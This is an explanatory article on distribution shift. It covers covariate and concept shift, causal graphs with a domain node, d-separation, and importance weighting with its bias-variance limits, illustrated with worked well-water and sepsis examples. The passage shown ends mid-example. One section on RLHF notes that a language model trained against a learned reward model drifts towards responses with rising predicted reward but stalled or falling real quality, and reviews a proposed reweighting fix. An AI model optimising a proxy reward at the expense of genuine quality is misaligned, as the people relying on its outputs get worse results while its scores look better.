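# Covariate, Concept and Conditional Distribution Shift: Definitions and Causal Graphs with a Domain Variable

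## Joint distributions, causal graphs and the domain variable

Distribution shift, or dataset shift, is a difference between the data a predictive model is trained on and the data it is later used on. The model takes inputs X, such as a patient's vital signs, and predicts a label Y, such as whether the patient has sepsis. The source domain is the setting that supplies the training data, and the target domain is the setting where the model is used. A domain may be a hospital, country, year or make of scanner. The standard guarantees of statistical learning assume that every example, in training and in use, is drawn independently from the same probability distribution. In *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021) observe that the field's large successes came on problems that fit this assumption, often because the training and test sets had been built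 to fit it, and that the same methods often perform poorly where it fails. Their examples include blurred or noisy images, and a detector of diabetic eye disease whose accuracy depended on socio-economic conditions in Thai clinics.

Knowing that data differ between two settings is not enough to choose a remedy, which also depends on why they differ. Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, give the fictional example of a sepsis model that works well at the hospital that developed it and badly at another. Investigators see that the inputs follow a different distribution at the second hospital and try a standard correction, which gives more weight to the training patients who resemble the new ones. It barely helps. The hospitals turn out to use different monitoring equipment, so the same patient yields different readings, and the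 right remedy is to calibrate the measurements. Probability theory is enough to describe how the distributions differ, but the literature uses causal graphs to describe what made them differ.

### Two ways to split a joint distribution

The joint distribution P(X,Y) assigns a probability to every combination of input and label. A shift is any difference between the joint distribution in the source domain and the one in the target domain. Let X and Y each take the values 0 and 1, and let the source domain have these probabilities:

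| | Y=1 | Y=0 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| X=1 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| X=0 | 0.04 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Total | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In this example, the label Y has P(Y=1)=0.2, and X has P(X=1|Y=1)=0.8 and P(X=1|Y=0)=0.1, so P(X=1) = 0.2×0.8 + 0.8×0.1 = 0.24. Predicting Y from X requires P(Y=1|X=1) = 0.16/0.24 = 2/3 and P(Y=1|X=0) = 0.04/0.76 = 1/19, or about 5%. Since 2/3 is above one half and 1/19 is below it, the most accurate rule is to predict Y=X, which is right in 0.16 + 0.72 = 88% of cases. Always predicting Y=0 would be right in 80%.

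The arithmetic went through two factorisations of the same table:

P(X,Y) = P(Y|X) P(X)

P(X,Y) = P(X|Y) P(Y)

For any variables X and Y, the joint distribution P(X, Y) in every domain equals both P(X) P(Y|X) and P(Y) P(X|Y). Setting these equal gives Bayes' rule, P(Y|X) = P(X|Y) P(Y) / P(X). The usual names for kinds of shift depend on which factor changes between the source and target domains and which is invariant, meaning it stays the same. For example, covariate shift is a change in P(X) with P(Y|X) invariant.

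A single change in one factorisation usually appears as two changes in the other. Suppose that P(Y=1) rises while P(X|Y) stays fixed. The inputs are now drawn from the Y=1 and Y=0 groups in different proportions, so P(X) changes, and by Bayes' rule P(Y|X) changes too. The same shift is therefore one change under P(X|Y)P(Y) but two under P(Y|X)P(X), and there is no reason in probability theory to prefer either description.

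### Causal graphs and mechanisms

A causal graph has a node for each variable. An arrow A→B means that A is a direct cause of B, so forcing A to a different value while holding everything else fixed would change the probabilities of B. The graphs here have no cycles, so following the arrows never leads from a variable back to itself.

The table above fits two such graphs, which both give the same four probabilities. In the exposure story (X→Y), X records whether a person drank from a contaminated well and Y whether that person fell ill. Of every 100 people, 24 drank from the well. Two thirds of them fell ill, as did one in 19 of the rest. In the symptom story (Y→X), Y records whether a person has a certain infection and X whether that person has a fever. Of every 100 people, 20 have the infection. Of those, 80% have a fever, as do 10% of the others for other reasons.

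More data from the same domain would not help to choose between the stories. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) point out in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* that methods which infer causal graphs from conditional independences cannot determine the direction of causation when there are only two variables. Stronger assumptions sometimes can. If the effect equals some function of the cause plus noise independent of the cause, real-valued data will generally fit such an equation in one direction only, with exceptions such as a linear function with Gaussian noise. For the well and the fever, we know the direction from background knowledge about wells and fevers.

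Both directions are common in practice. Predicting illness from exposure is causal prediction, from cause to effect, while predicting infection from fever is anticausal prediction, from effect to cause. Schölkopf and colleagues give handwritten digit recognition as another example of anticausal prediction. A person's intention to write a 7 produces a hand movement, which produces the image, so the label causes the input.

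A causal graph specifies a factorisation of the joint distribution, which the table does not. The mechanism of a variable is its conditional distribution given its direct causes, or its marginal distribution if it has no causes in the graph. In the exposure story the mechanisms are P(X) and P(Y|X). In the symptom story they are P(Y) and P(X|Y), and P(Y|X) only follows from them by Bayes' rule. In larger graphs too, the joint distribution is the product of the mechanisms of all the variables. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, write a mechanism as an equation, y = f(x, u), where u stands for every influence on Y that the graph leaves out. They assume that the equation stays the same unless an intervention targets it specifically.

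This field relies heavily on the assumption that one mechanism can change while the others stay fixed. Schölkopf and colleagues (2012) state it in terms of information: P(effect|cause) contains no information about P(cause), so a change in one is no reason to expect a change in the other. Their example is splicing, in which cells cut and rejoin gene transcripts. Genomic sequences differ between species, but the basic splicing machinery has plausibly stayed stable through evolution, so a model of it might carry over from one species to another. The reversed factors, P(effect) and P(cause|effect), lack this independence. Both derive from the same two mechanisms, so a change in either mechanism usually changes both factors.

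Opinions differ on how many mechanisms change at once. Schölkopf and colleagues derived the "sparse mechanism shift" hypothesis from the independence of mechanisms. Under this hypothesis, a new environment usually changes only a few mechanisms, so a learner could reuse the rest. Butler and colleagues hold that in healthcare, several components of P(X,Y) change at once more often than not. The two views are compatible, since changing one mechanism can alter several statistical components, but they lead to very different expectations about how often a real case will fit neatly into one category.

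### Reading independence from a graph

A graph with three or more variables implies conditional independences, and d-separation is the rule for finding them. The rule depends on how information passes through the middle variable of a path.

In a chain A→B→C, A and C are associated, and fixing B removes the association. If smoking affects body weight only through lung cancer, then smokers lose weight more often than non-smokers, but smoking is not associated with weight loss among people who all have the disease, or among people who all lack it. The same is true of a common cause A←B→C. The number of storks in a European country predicts its birth rate reasonably well, though neither affects the other. If the size of the country accounts for both, the association disappears among countries of equal size.

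A collider A→B←C behaves in the opposite way. A and C are independent, and fixing B makes them dependent. Pearl and Bareinboim give the example of two coins. The tosses are independent, but they become dependent once a truthful witness reports that at least one coin shows tails. The probability that the first coin shows tails is then 2/3, and it rises to 1 if the second shows heads or falls to 1/2 if the second shows tails.

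A set of variables B blocks a path if the path has a chain or common-cause node in B, or a collider that is outside B and has no descendant in B. If B blocks every path between A and C, then B d-separates A from C, and A and C are independent given B in every distribution that the graph can generate. If B is empty, it blocks only the paths that contain a collider.

### The domain variable

To represent a shift in the graph, we add a node D that indexes the domain and takes the values "source" and "target". An arrow from D to a variable means that the variable's mechanism may differ between the domains. Whether a distribution is invariant then becomes a question of independence from D, which we can check using d-separation. In *Domain Adaptation by Using Causal Inference to Predict Invariant Conditional Distributions*, Magliacane, van Ommen and colleagues (2018) use the rule that if B d-separates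 D from A, then P(A|B) is the same in both domains.

Suppose that D has a single arrow, into X. In the exposure story, the graph is D→X→Y. Perhaps more people in the target town live near the well. X is in the middle of a chain, so it d-separates D from Y and P(Y|X) is invariant, but the overall rate of illness, P(Y), may change. In the symptom story, the graph is D→X←Y. Perhaps a second illness that also causes fever is going round in the target town. X is now a collider, so D and Y are independent unless we condition on X, and P(Y) is invariant. Conditioning on X opens the path between D and Y, so P(Y|X), which a model that predicts Y from X has learned, may differ in the target town. Both stories have the same source table and D points into X in both, so the direction of the arrow between X and Y determines whether P(Y|X) is guaranteed to be invariant.

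The domain variable D can point into X or into Y, whether X causes Y or Y causes X. The four combinations correspond to covariate shift (D→X→Y), concept shift (X→Y←D), label shift (D→Y→X) and conditional shift (Y→X←D).

An arrow from D to a variable allows for a difference between the domains but does not assert one. Pearl and Bareinboim add an arrow wherever a discrepancy "might" exist. A missing arrow asserts that there is no difference, so the useful content of the graph is in the arrows the modeller omits. A modeller could draw arrows from D to every variable and never be wrong, but, as Pearl and Bareinboim note, that graph allows no exchange of information between the domains.

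Leaving an arrow out of a causal graph can be a strong assumption, as an example from Butler and colleagues shows. In their graph, smoking raises the risk of lung cancer, and lung cancer causes weight loss. A health service then widens its screening criteria. Doctors diagnose some patients earlier, when they are less sick, which changes the average weight loss, so the graph has one arrow from screening policy to weight loss. But the variable to be predicted is the diagnosis of lung cancer, and wider screening may well raise the share of cancers that are diagnosed. If it does, the graph needs a second arrow from screening policy to diagnosis, and P(diagnosis|smoking) can no longer be assumed to stay the same when the policy changes. Deciding whether to include this arrow requires knowledge of screening programmes that theorems about graphs can't provide.

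Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) stress in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* that no amount of source data alone can establish that a conditional distribution is invariant, because invariance is a relation between two domains. Pearl and Bareinboim concede that knowing which mechanisms two populations share is more demanding than knowing the causal graph of either one.

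The reading rule works in only one direction. P(A|B) may be invariant even if B does not d-separate D from A. In the symptom example, D might change both P(Y) and P(X|Y), and the two changes might cancel exactly, leaving P(Y|X) unchanged. Concluding that a distribution does differ requires a further assumption, faithfulness, which rules out independences that the graph does not imply. An arrow also doesn't show how large a change is. A mechanism that shifts by a tenth of a percentage point gets the same arrow as one that reverses completely, although only the reversal would worry the user of a model.

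### Where the device comes from

The domain variable has had many names. Mooij, Magliacane and Claassen (2016), in *Joint Causal Inference from Multiple Contexts*, list force variables, decision variables, regime indicators, selection variables and the environment variable, and add their own term, context variables. The earliest item on the list dates from 1993, when Pearl used an extra node to mark whether somebody had intervened on a variable. Dawid (2020), in *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, credits Pearl with inventing the node and adds that he seems to have dropped it soon afterwards, for reasons Dawid finds obscure.

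Dawid made it the centre of his approach. His simplest example has a treatment T, a response Y and a regime indicator F with three values: doctors give everyone the active treatment, doctors give everyone the control, or an outside process that nobody controls determines who gets which. Observational data come from the third regime, but a decision-maker wants to know about the other two. The data are useful if Y is independent of F given T, meaning that the response among treated patients has the same distribution however they came to be treated. In the graph, this means there is no arrow from F to Y.

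Selection diagrams, introduced by Pearl and Bareinboim, apply the idea to differences between populations. Pearl and Bareinboim imagine using the results of a randomised trial in Los Angeles to estimate a treatment's effect in New York, where a covariate Z has a different distribution. If Z is age, and the treatment has the same effect at each age in both cities, the effect in New York is the average of the age-specific effects from Los Angeles, weighted by New York's age distribution. If Z is instead proficiency in a language, it is correlated with age but affects neither treatment nor outcome. Suppose that neither study measured age, and that the two cities have the same age distribution but New Yorkers acquire the skill younger. The Los Angeles result then applies to New York unchanged, and reweighting it by Z would introduce an error. The age graph can produce any distribution of the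 measured variables that the language graph can. Pearl and Bareinboim conclude that whether a result transfers is a causal question that cannot be answered from the observed statistics, as in the simpler example of the well and the fever.

Selection diagrams were designed for studying the effects of treatments. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim (2023), in *Transportable Representations for Domain Generalization*, apply them to prediction. They count a variable as invariant only if both the function that determines it and the distribution of the unobserved influences on it match across domains. An arrow from D therefore represents a change in either one, without showing which changed. Schölkopf and colleagues saw this as a limitation as early as 2012. Sometimes only the noise differs and the function stays fixed, which a learner could exploit, but the graph cannot represent this case.

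The notation also works only if the domains share a causal structure. Mooij and colleagues mention a car in which the engine drives the wheels when the car goes uphill, but the wheels drive the engine when it goes downhill. Combining both situations in one graph puts arrows in both directions between engine and wheels, which creates a cycle. Pearl and Bareinboim treat such reversals as beyond the scope of their diagrams.

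### Whether a domain can be a node

A reader with some statistics may object that D does not belong in the graph because nodes represent random variables, and "Hospital B" is not the outcome of a chance process. The reader may also object to drawing arrows from D, since arrows represent causes and a hospital's name does not cause fever.

The domain variable can be treated as non-random or given a distribution, and either approach is sufficient. Dawid takes the first approach, drawing the indicator as a square to mark that it has no distribution. He observes that "Y is independent of F given T" still makes sense, because it means that the conditional distribution of Y given T is the same in every regime. *A Formal Treatment of Sequential Ignorability* (2013), which works in the same framework and allows regimes to be locations or periods of time, states that the indicator "has the logical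 status of a parameter, rather than a random variable". Mooij and colleagues instead give the context a distribution, the share of the pooled data that comes from each context. With 9,000 source patients and 1,000 target patients, P(D=source) is 0.9. This figure reflects only how the data were collected. Sampling 5,000 patients from each domain would change the pooled distribution but not P(Y|X) within each domain.

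Dawid's reply needs some care in the proofs. *Potential Outcome and Decision Theoretic Foundations for Statistical Causality* (2023) criticises a step in which Dawid treats several regime indicators as if they were independent random variables, and shows by example that the conclusion can fail without further assumptions about which combinations of their values can occur. This problem does not arise with a single D with two values, because there are no other indicators to combine it with. A warning in *Extended Conditional Independence and Applications in Causal Inference* (2015) matters more for prediction. Even where the independence holds, not every version of a conditional expectation from one regime is valid in another. The difficulty arises with values that never occur in one of the domains. If nobody in the source domain had a fever (X=1), the source data would not constrain P(Y|X=1),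 so knowing that this quantity is invariant would not help to predict Y in the target domain.

Causally, D stands in for the unnamed factors that make the domains differ, such as equipment, referral habits or the age of the local population. Mooij and colleagues allow the context to be a laboratory, the time of day or the sex of the patients, none of which anyone would call an intervention. Dawid goes further and says the arrows in his graphs need no causal reading, because he takes them to represent only the independences they imply.

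The objection is based on a real requirement, which Mooij and colleagues call exogeneity: X and Y must not influence D. This is easy to defend when D is a patient's age group or an experimental condition fixed in advance. It can fail when D is a treatment that a doctor chooses after examining the patient. It also fails for domains if, say, the sickest patients travel to the target hospital because of how sick they are. The arrow then runs from Y to D, so a graph in which D has only outgoing arrows is wrong for that pair of hospitals.

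## Covariate shift: the inputs change and the rule from input to label does not

Covariate shift is a change in P(X) that leaves P(Y|X) unchanged. "Covariate" is the statistical term for an input variable. Butler and colleagues give the example of a model trained on younger patients and then applied to an older population. This is covariate shift if patients with the same age and readings are equally likely to be ill in both domains.

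In the causal graph D→X→Y, X blocks the only path between D and Y, so Y is independent of D given X. We can also derive this by multiplying the mechanisms. If we assign D a distribution, the graph implies P(D,X,Y) = P(D) P(X|D) P(Y|X), and dividing both sides by P(D,X) = P(D) P(X|D) gives P(Y|X,D) = P(Y|X). Once we know the input, knowing the domain adds no information about the label. Some other graphs also leave P(Y|X) invariant, but this is the standard one.

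The invariance of P(Y|X) depends mainly on the missing arrow from D to Y. In *Scalable Causal Domain Adaptation*, Javidian, Pandey and Jamshidi (2021) state this assumption explicitly and call it strong and restrictive. Invariance also depends on which inputs the model uses. They split a diabetes dataset into a source domain of patients under 50 and a target domain of patients aged 50 or over. In their graph, conditioning on blurred vision and weakness opens a path between age and diabetes, while conditioning only on delayed healing and partial paresis (a partial loss of movement) blocks every path. A model with all four symptoms had a mean squared error of 0.29 on the older patients. A model with only the last two was less accurate on the younger patients but had an error of 0.221 on the older ones. The improvement fits their graph but is weak evidence for it, since it comes from one split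 of one dataset and they concede that the causes of type 2 diabetes are unknown.

### Weighting the source data

The standard remedy comes from Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, who had sample surveys and designed experiments in mind. The people who answer a survey may be older than the population, and an experimenter may test mostly high doses of a drug that doctors will prescribe in low ones. The observed inputs are then unrepresentative, even if the response to any given input is the same. Shimodaira's proposal was to multiply each source example's contribution to the fit by

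w(x) = P_T(x) / P_S(x),

where P_S and P_T stand for the source and target distributions. This quantity is now known as the importance weight or density ratio. Inputs that are more common in the target domain count for more, and inputs that are rarer there count for less.

The aim is to minimise the expected loss in the target domain, where the loss ℓ(h(x),y) measures how bad the prediction h(x) is if the label turns out to be y. We have labels only from the source domain. Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, set out the proof that the weighted source loss equals the target loss. For discrete variables it runs as follows, with each sum over all x and y:

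Σ P_S(x,y) w(x) ℓ(h(x),y)

= Σ P_S(x) P_S(y|x) [P_T(x)/P_S(x)] ℓ(h(x),y)

= Σ P_T(x) P_S(y|x) ℓ(h(x),y)

= Σ P_T(x) P_T(y|x) ℓ(h(x),y).

The last line is the expected loss in the target domain. The proof uses two assumptions. The first, called overlap, is that every input that occurs in the target domain is also possible in the source domain. P_S(x) can only cancel if it is above zero wherever P_T(x) is. The second is covariate shift, which allows the final step to replace P_S(y|x) with P_T(y|x). If P(Y|X) had changed as well, the correct weight would be P_T(x,y)/P_S(x,y), and calculating it requires labels from the target domain.

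The weights for covariate shift need only unlabelled target inputs. One way to estimate them is to pool the inputs from both domains and train a classifier to guess which domain each came from. By Bayes' rule,

w(x) = [P(D=target|x) / P(D=source|x)] × [P(D=source) / P(D=target)].

*Transporting Predictions via Double Machine Learning* (2025) takes this approach to predict outcomes for students whose outcomes are missing from the data.

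### A fall in accuracy with the best rule unchanged

Take the well example again, in which X is drinking from the well, Y is falling ill, and P(X=1) is 0.24 in the source town. Suppose that it is 0.6 in the target town and that the well is equally dangerous in both. The weights are 0.6/0.24 = 2.5 for people who drank from the well and 0.4/0.76 = 0.526 for people who did not. (A classifier would find the same numbers. Among 1,000 people from each town, 240 source and 600 target residents drank from the well, and 600/240 = 2.5.) Multiplying the source probabilities by the weights gives the target probabilities:

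| | Source probability | Weight | Target probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| X=1, Y=1 | 0.16 | 2.5 | 0.400 |
| X=1, Y=0 | 0.08 | 2.5 | 0.200 |
| X=0, Y=1 | 0.04 | 0.526 | 0.021 |
| X=0, Y=0 | 0.72 | 0.526 | 0.379 |

The rate of illness, P(Y=1), rises from 0.2 to 0.421. The rule that predicts Y=X is right in 77.9% of cases (0.400 + 0.379), down from 88%.

No other rule would do better. The probability of illness is unchanged both for people who drank from the well and for those who did not, so predicting the likelier outcome for each group still means predicting Y=X. In both towns the rule is wrong about a third of the people who drank from the well, and accuracy is lower in the target town because it has more of them. Retraining with importance weights would produce the same rule and the same 77.9% accuracy. The ten-point drop does not mean that the model learned something false about wells.

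### Models too simple for the true function

A model can also do worse than it needs to under covariate shift. This happens if the model is misspecified, meaning that the class of functions it can represent doesn't include the true one. Suppose that y = x² exactly, that x is uniform on [0,1] in the source domain, and that we fit a straight line by least squares. The slope is the covariance of x and x² divided by the variance of x:

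(1/4 − 1/2 × 1/3) / (1/12) = 1.

The line must pass through the means, so the intercept is 1/3 − 1/2 = −1/6, and the best line is x − 1/6. Its mean squared error is only 1/180, because a line approximates a short stretch of a parabola fairly well.

Now let x be uniform on [1,2] in the target domain. The true function is the same, but the mean squared error of the line is the integral of (x² − x + 1/6)² from 1 to 2, which is 241/180, or 241 times the source error. At x=2 the line predicts 1.83 and the true value is 4. The line 3x − 13/6 has an error of only 1/180 on [1,2]. Fitting to the source data gave a different line because the best straight-line approximation to a curve depends on which part of the curve is fitted.

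Importance weights correct this if the source domain covers the target inputs. Let x be uniform on [0,2] in the source domain and on [1,2] in the target domain. The unweighted line, 2x − 2/3, has an error of 16/180 on the target inputs. The weights are 2 on [1,2] and 0 below 1, so only the upper half of the source data affects the weighted fit. The weighted line is 3x − 13/6, and its error on the target inputs is 1/180.

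If we fit a quadratic instead of a line, the weights become unnecessary, because any three distinct points determine the parabola, wherever they lie. Shimodaira proved a general version of this for large samples. If the model is misspecified, the density ratio is the optimal weight. If the model is correct, the optimal weight is the same for every example, so ordinary maximum likelihood is best. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, gives a short argument for the correct-model case. Let the loss be the negative log-probability that the model assigns to the observed label, and let θ* be the true parameter. At any input x, the expected loss of another parameter θ exceeds that of θ* by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two predicted distributions, which is never negative. So θ* is the best choice at every input, and therefore under any average over inputs.

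In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023) extended the result to finite samples. They proved that with a correct parametric model and enough data, no algorithm beats unweighted maximum likelihood by more than a constant factor in the worst case. In linear regression, if the d inputs are independent standard normals in the source domain and the target domain shifts their mean by a vector α without changing their variances, the excess error is proportional to (‖α‖² + d)/n, up to a logarithmic factor. With ten inputs that each shift by one standard deviation, this is 20/n, twice the 10/n with no shift, and weighting does not help reduce the increase.

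The result does not extend to every model. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that earlier work proved unweighted fitting suboptimal for kernel regression, which has no fixed number of parameters. They also show that in some misspecified cases unweighted maximum likelihood converges to the wrong answer, while the weighted version converges to the right one if the density ratio has an upper bound.

### Target inputs that the source lacks

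If the source inputs lie in [0,1] and the target inputs in [1,2], every source example has a weight of zero, except possibly one at exactly x=1. Importance weighting then leaves nothing to fit, so it cannot correct the line's original failure. *Designing Randomized Experiments to Predict Unit-Specific Treatment Effects* (2023) makes overlap a formal condition of its weighted estimator, requiring every covariate pattern in the target population to also exist in the source population.

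A more flexible model would not solve the problem either. Many functions equal x² on [0,1] but differ greatly from it on [1,2], and the source data give no reason to prefer one over another. The quadratic model predicts correctly on [1,2] only because the modeller assumed a form that rules out the alternatives. The source examples cannot show whether that assumption holds on [1,2].

Ruan, Dubois and Maddison (2022), in *Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift*, prove a general version of this for representations, the features that a model computes from its inputs before predicting. They compare any representation chosen using only the source domain with a useless one that maps every input to the same value. Under mild assumptions, for every target domain outside the source's range where the chosen representation does better, there are many where it does worse.

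Ruan and colleagues also suggest a remedy for domains that do not overlap, which is to find a representation in which they do. Photographs and sketches of dogs have almost no pixel patterns in common, but a caption might describe both as "a dog". A representation trained to match images with captions can therefore place them close together, and a classifier trained on the photographs may then work on the sketches. Ruan and colleagues suggest that this helps explain the robustness of CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million pairs of images and text. This is consistent with their impossibility result, because the captions supply information about sketches that labelled photographs alone lack.

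### Too few samples where the weights are large

Overlap may hold and still be of little use. If only 1% of people in the source town drank from the well, against 60% in the target town, each well drinker in the source sample has a weight of 60. In a sample of 1,000, about ten people would supply 60% of the total weight, and the fit would depend heavily on whether six or eight of them fell ill.

Kish's design effect, a measure from survey statistics, approximates how much weighting inflates the variance, and *Designing Randomized Experiments to Predict Unit-Specific Treatment Effects* uses it for this purpose. It equals one plus the square of the weights' coefficient of variation, which is their standard deviation divided by their mean. Dividing the sample size by the design effect gives the effective sample size. With weights of 2.5 and 0.526, the design effect is 1.71, so 1,000 source examples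 give an effective sample size of about 585. In the town where 1% drank from the well, the design effect is about 36, and 1,000 examples give an effective sample size of 28.

The design effect of weighting rises quickly with the number of shifted inputs. If one normally distributed input shifts by one standard deviation, the density ratio is exp(x − 1/2), which has no upper bound, and the design effect is e, or about 2.7. If ten independent inputs each shift by one standard deviation, the design effect is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and a million source examples have an effective sample size of about 45. The same shift only doubled the error of a correct linear model fitted without weights. Theorems about weighting, such as that of Ge and colleagues, often assume a bounded density ratio, which does not hold even in this simple example. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to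 Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) tries to avoid this assumption.

The usual compromise is to weaken the weights. Shimodaira raises them to a power λ between 0 and 1, where 0 gives no weighting and 1 gives full weighting. Relative weights replace the denominator P_S(x) with a mixture of the two distributions, (1−λ)P_S(x) + λP_T(x), so that no weight can exceed 1/λ. With λ = 0.5, this shrinks the weight of 60 to just under 2. As Kimura and Hino note, both methods accept some bias in exchange for stability. Shimodaira chose λ with an information criterion, and later authors used cross-validation with weighted errors. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) argues that picking a single exponent ignores the uncertainty about how much correction the data can support, and proposes averaging models instead.

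According to these results, reweighting helps when the model is misspecified, the source covers the target inputs, and there are enough source examples where the weights are large. It has nothing to correct when the model is correctly specified and data are plentiful, and it fails when the source does not cover the target inputs.

### Reweighting large models

The theorem by Ge and colleagues assumes that the training loss has a unique minimum, but a network with more parameters than examples can usually fit the same training data in many ways. The theorem therefore doesn't establish their suggestion that modern networks are expressive enough to be treated as approximately correct, which would make importance weights unnecessary.

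Weights should also matter less in large networks for a separate reason. If a network can fit every training example perfectly, its loss on each is at or near zero, so multiplying that loss by 2.5 changes almost nothing. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) reviews earlier findings that importance weighting with common losses does not change the model that training eventually reaches on separable data (data whose classes the model can divide without error), and that larger models respond less to weights than smaller ones. A small project, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), found the same pattern. Weights changed the predictions of image classifiers early in training, and they seemed to work better with more regularisation, which stops a network from fitting every example. The project's direct test of covariate shift was inconclusive, and the paper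 suggests that the dataset may have been unsuitable.

Reward models for language models are a more promising case. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses from a language model, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and further training pushes the language model towards responses with high predicted reward. As the language model changes, its responses become less like those the reward model learned from, and predicted reward keeps rising while the quality people perceive stalls or falls. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) analyses this as covariate shift with a misspecified model, where X is a prompt with two responses and Y is the preferred response. Training changes which responses occur, but the paper assumes that it doesn't change which of two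 given responses people prefer.

The weights are unusually easy to obtain here because a language model assigns a known probability to every response. For each response in a pair, Ackermann and colleagues divide its probability under the current model by its probability under the original one, then multiply the two ratios to get the pair's weight. They retrain the reward model on the old comparisons with these weights and continue training the language model. They tested the method on summarisation, using a larger reward model in place of human judges. A language model with one billion parameters beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time after standard training and 73.6% of the time after three rounds of their method.

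It is less clear that the weights caused the improvement. To reduce variance, the method raises them to the power 0.001, which turns a ratio of a million into 1.014. It also changes a penalty that keeps the language model close to a reference model, using the model from the previous round as the reference instead of the original. In a separate comparison with one run per method, standard training scored 59.6%, the new penalty alone 67.5%, and the full method 68.6% after two rounds and 71.7% after three. Most of the gain at two rounds therefore came without any reweighting, and the remaining 1.1 points are smaller than the variation between runs in the main experiment. Overlap also holds only in theory here. Every possible response has a probability above zero, but one with a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰ under the original model will never appear in the comparisons.

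One way to avoid extreme weights is to calculate them from a learned representation. Two photographs may differ in thousands of pixels that are irrelevant to the label, and each difference can affect the density ratio. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) shows that if the representation keeps everything in the input that is relevant to the label, weights based on it still recover the target loss, and they average out the variation among inputs that share a representation. The method had the highest mean target accuracy of four variants across six synthetic and real datasets. The representation must also retain the relevant information in the target domain, which source labels alone cannot guarantee.

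Developers of language models also use weights to choose training text. *DataFlex* (2026), citing work by Zhao and colleagues, explains that selecting documents amounts to giving each a weight of 0 or 1, and mixing sources amounts to giving each source one weight. *Investigating the Impact of Data Selection Strategies on Language Model Performance* (2025) describes a method that estimates the density ratio from counts of short word sequences and resamples documents accordingly. The paper reports gains on several language-understanding tasks from training on text matched to the target, but criticises the word counts for ignoring context. *Soup-of-Experts* (2025) reports that mixing sources to resemble a specialist's target text produces much better specialist models than generic training.

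These methods use the density ratio, but their setting is only roughly covariate shift. A language model predicts the next word Y from the preceding text X. After "the mouse", the likely next words differ between a biology textbook and a computer manual, so changing the mixture of documents changes P(Y|X) as well as P(X). When X is several pages long, the kind of document is usually obvious, so P(Y|X) changes less.

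Some recent reweighting methods are unrelated to covariate shift. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Data Schedule*, kept the amount of text from each source fixed and changed only how strongly each source's loss counted. In controlled experiments with general knowledge and mathematics, a single model trained this way beat the best score that training in successive stages had reached on each. Their automatic version sets each source's weight from the running size of its loss, to balance the sources during training. The formula has no target distribution, so the gains are evidence about how to train on a mixture, but little evidence about whether density ratios help a large model in a new domain.

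## Concept shift: the rule from input to label changes

Concept shift is a change in P(Y|X), so that the same input has different probabilities of each label in the two domains. It is "pure" if P(X) stays the same. Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues (2013), in *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation*, give the example of a reader looking for a home who wants a news portal to pick out articles about houses to live in, but not about holiday homes. After buying a house, the reader starts planning a holiday and wants the reverse. The labels of the articles have swapped, although the articles themselves are the same. Covariate shift would occur if the portal instead hired an editor with a different writing style, which would change the articles but not the reader's interests.

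The standard graph for concept shift is D→Y←X. If we again assign D a distribution, the graph implies

P(D,X,Y) = P(D) P(X) P(Y|X,D).

Summing over Y gives P(D,X) = P(D) P(X), so X is independent of D and P(X) is invariant. Dividing the joint distribution by P(D,X) gives P(Y|X,D), which still contains D. Both results also follow from the graph. The collider Y blocks the only path between D and X, so X is independent of D. Conditioning on X does not block the direct arrow from D to Y, so Y can depend on D given X.

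When the mechanism that produces the label Y changes, P(X) is only guaranteed to stay the same if none of the inputs is an effect of Y. Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, where they call such a change target drift. If some inputs are effects of Y, the change can spread to them. Suppose a model predicts illness from two inputs, whether someone drinks well water and whether they have a fever. A filter on the well would reduce illness among the people who drink from it, so fewer of them would have fevers.

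### The well with a filter

The well is still the only input, and P(X=1) = 0.24 in both towns. The target town filters the water, which lowers the share of well drinkers who fall ill from two thirds to one third. The risk for everyone else stays at 1/19.

| | Source probability | Target probability |
|---|---|---|
| X=1, Y=1 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| X=1, Y=0 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| X=0, Y=1 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| X=0, Y=0 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

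In the target town, the source rule, Y=X, is right in 80% of cases (0.08 + 0.72), down from 88%. Always predicting Y=0 is right in 88% (0.16 + 0.72), up from 80%, so it is now the more accurate rule.

In the well example, no other rule could recover the accuracy lost under covariate shift. With the filter, accuracy falls by eight points, and switching rules recovers all eight. Importance weighting cannot find the better rule because P_T(x)/P_S(x) is 1 for every input, so retraining with those weights gives the source rule again.

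Some concept shifts change P(Y|X) without changing the most likely label for any input. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (Webb, Hyde and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a factory with two products, each making up half of its output and each with a 10% defect rate. The factory then halves the defect rate of one product. "No defect" is still the more likely outcome for both, and a model that always predicts it is now right 92.5% of the time instead of 90%. Gama and colleagues hold that, for prediction, only changes that affect the decision require adaptation. That is reasonable if only the decision is used, but a company that sets warranty prices from the predicted probability would, without updating its model, still charge for a 10% risk on a product whose risk is now 5%.

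### Why unlabelled target data are not enough

Suppose we have unlimited labelled data from the source town and unlimited unlabelled data from a target town. The target could be town A or town B, both with P(X=1) = 0.24. In A, people fall ill at the same rates as in the source town for each value of X. In B the labels are reversed, perhaps because the well is the only clean water there, so P(Y=1|X=1) is 1/3 and P(Y=1|X=0) is 18/19.

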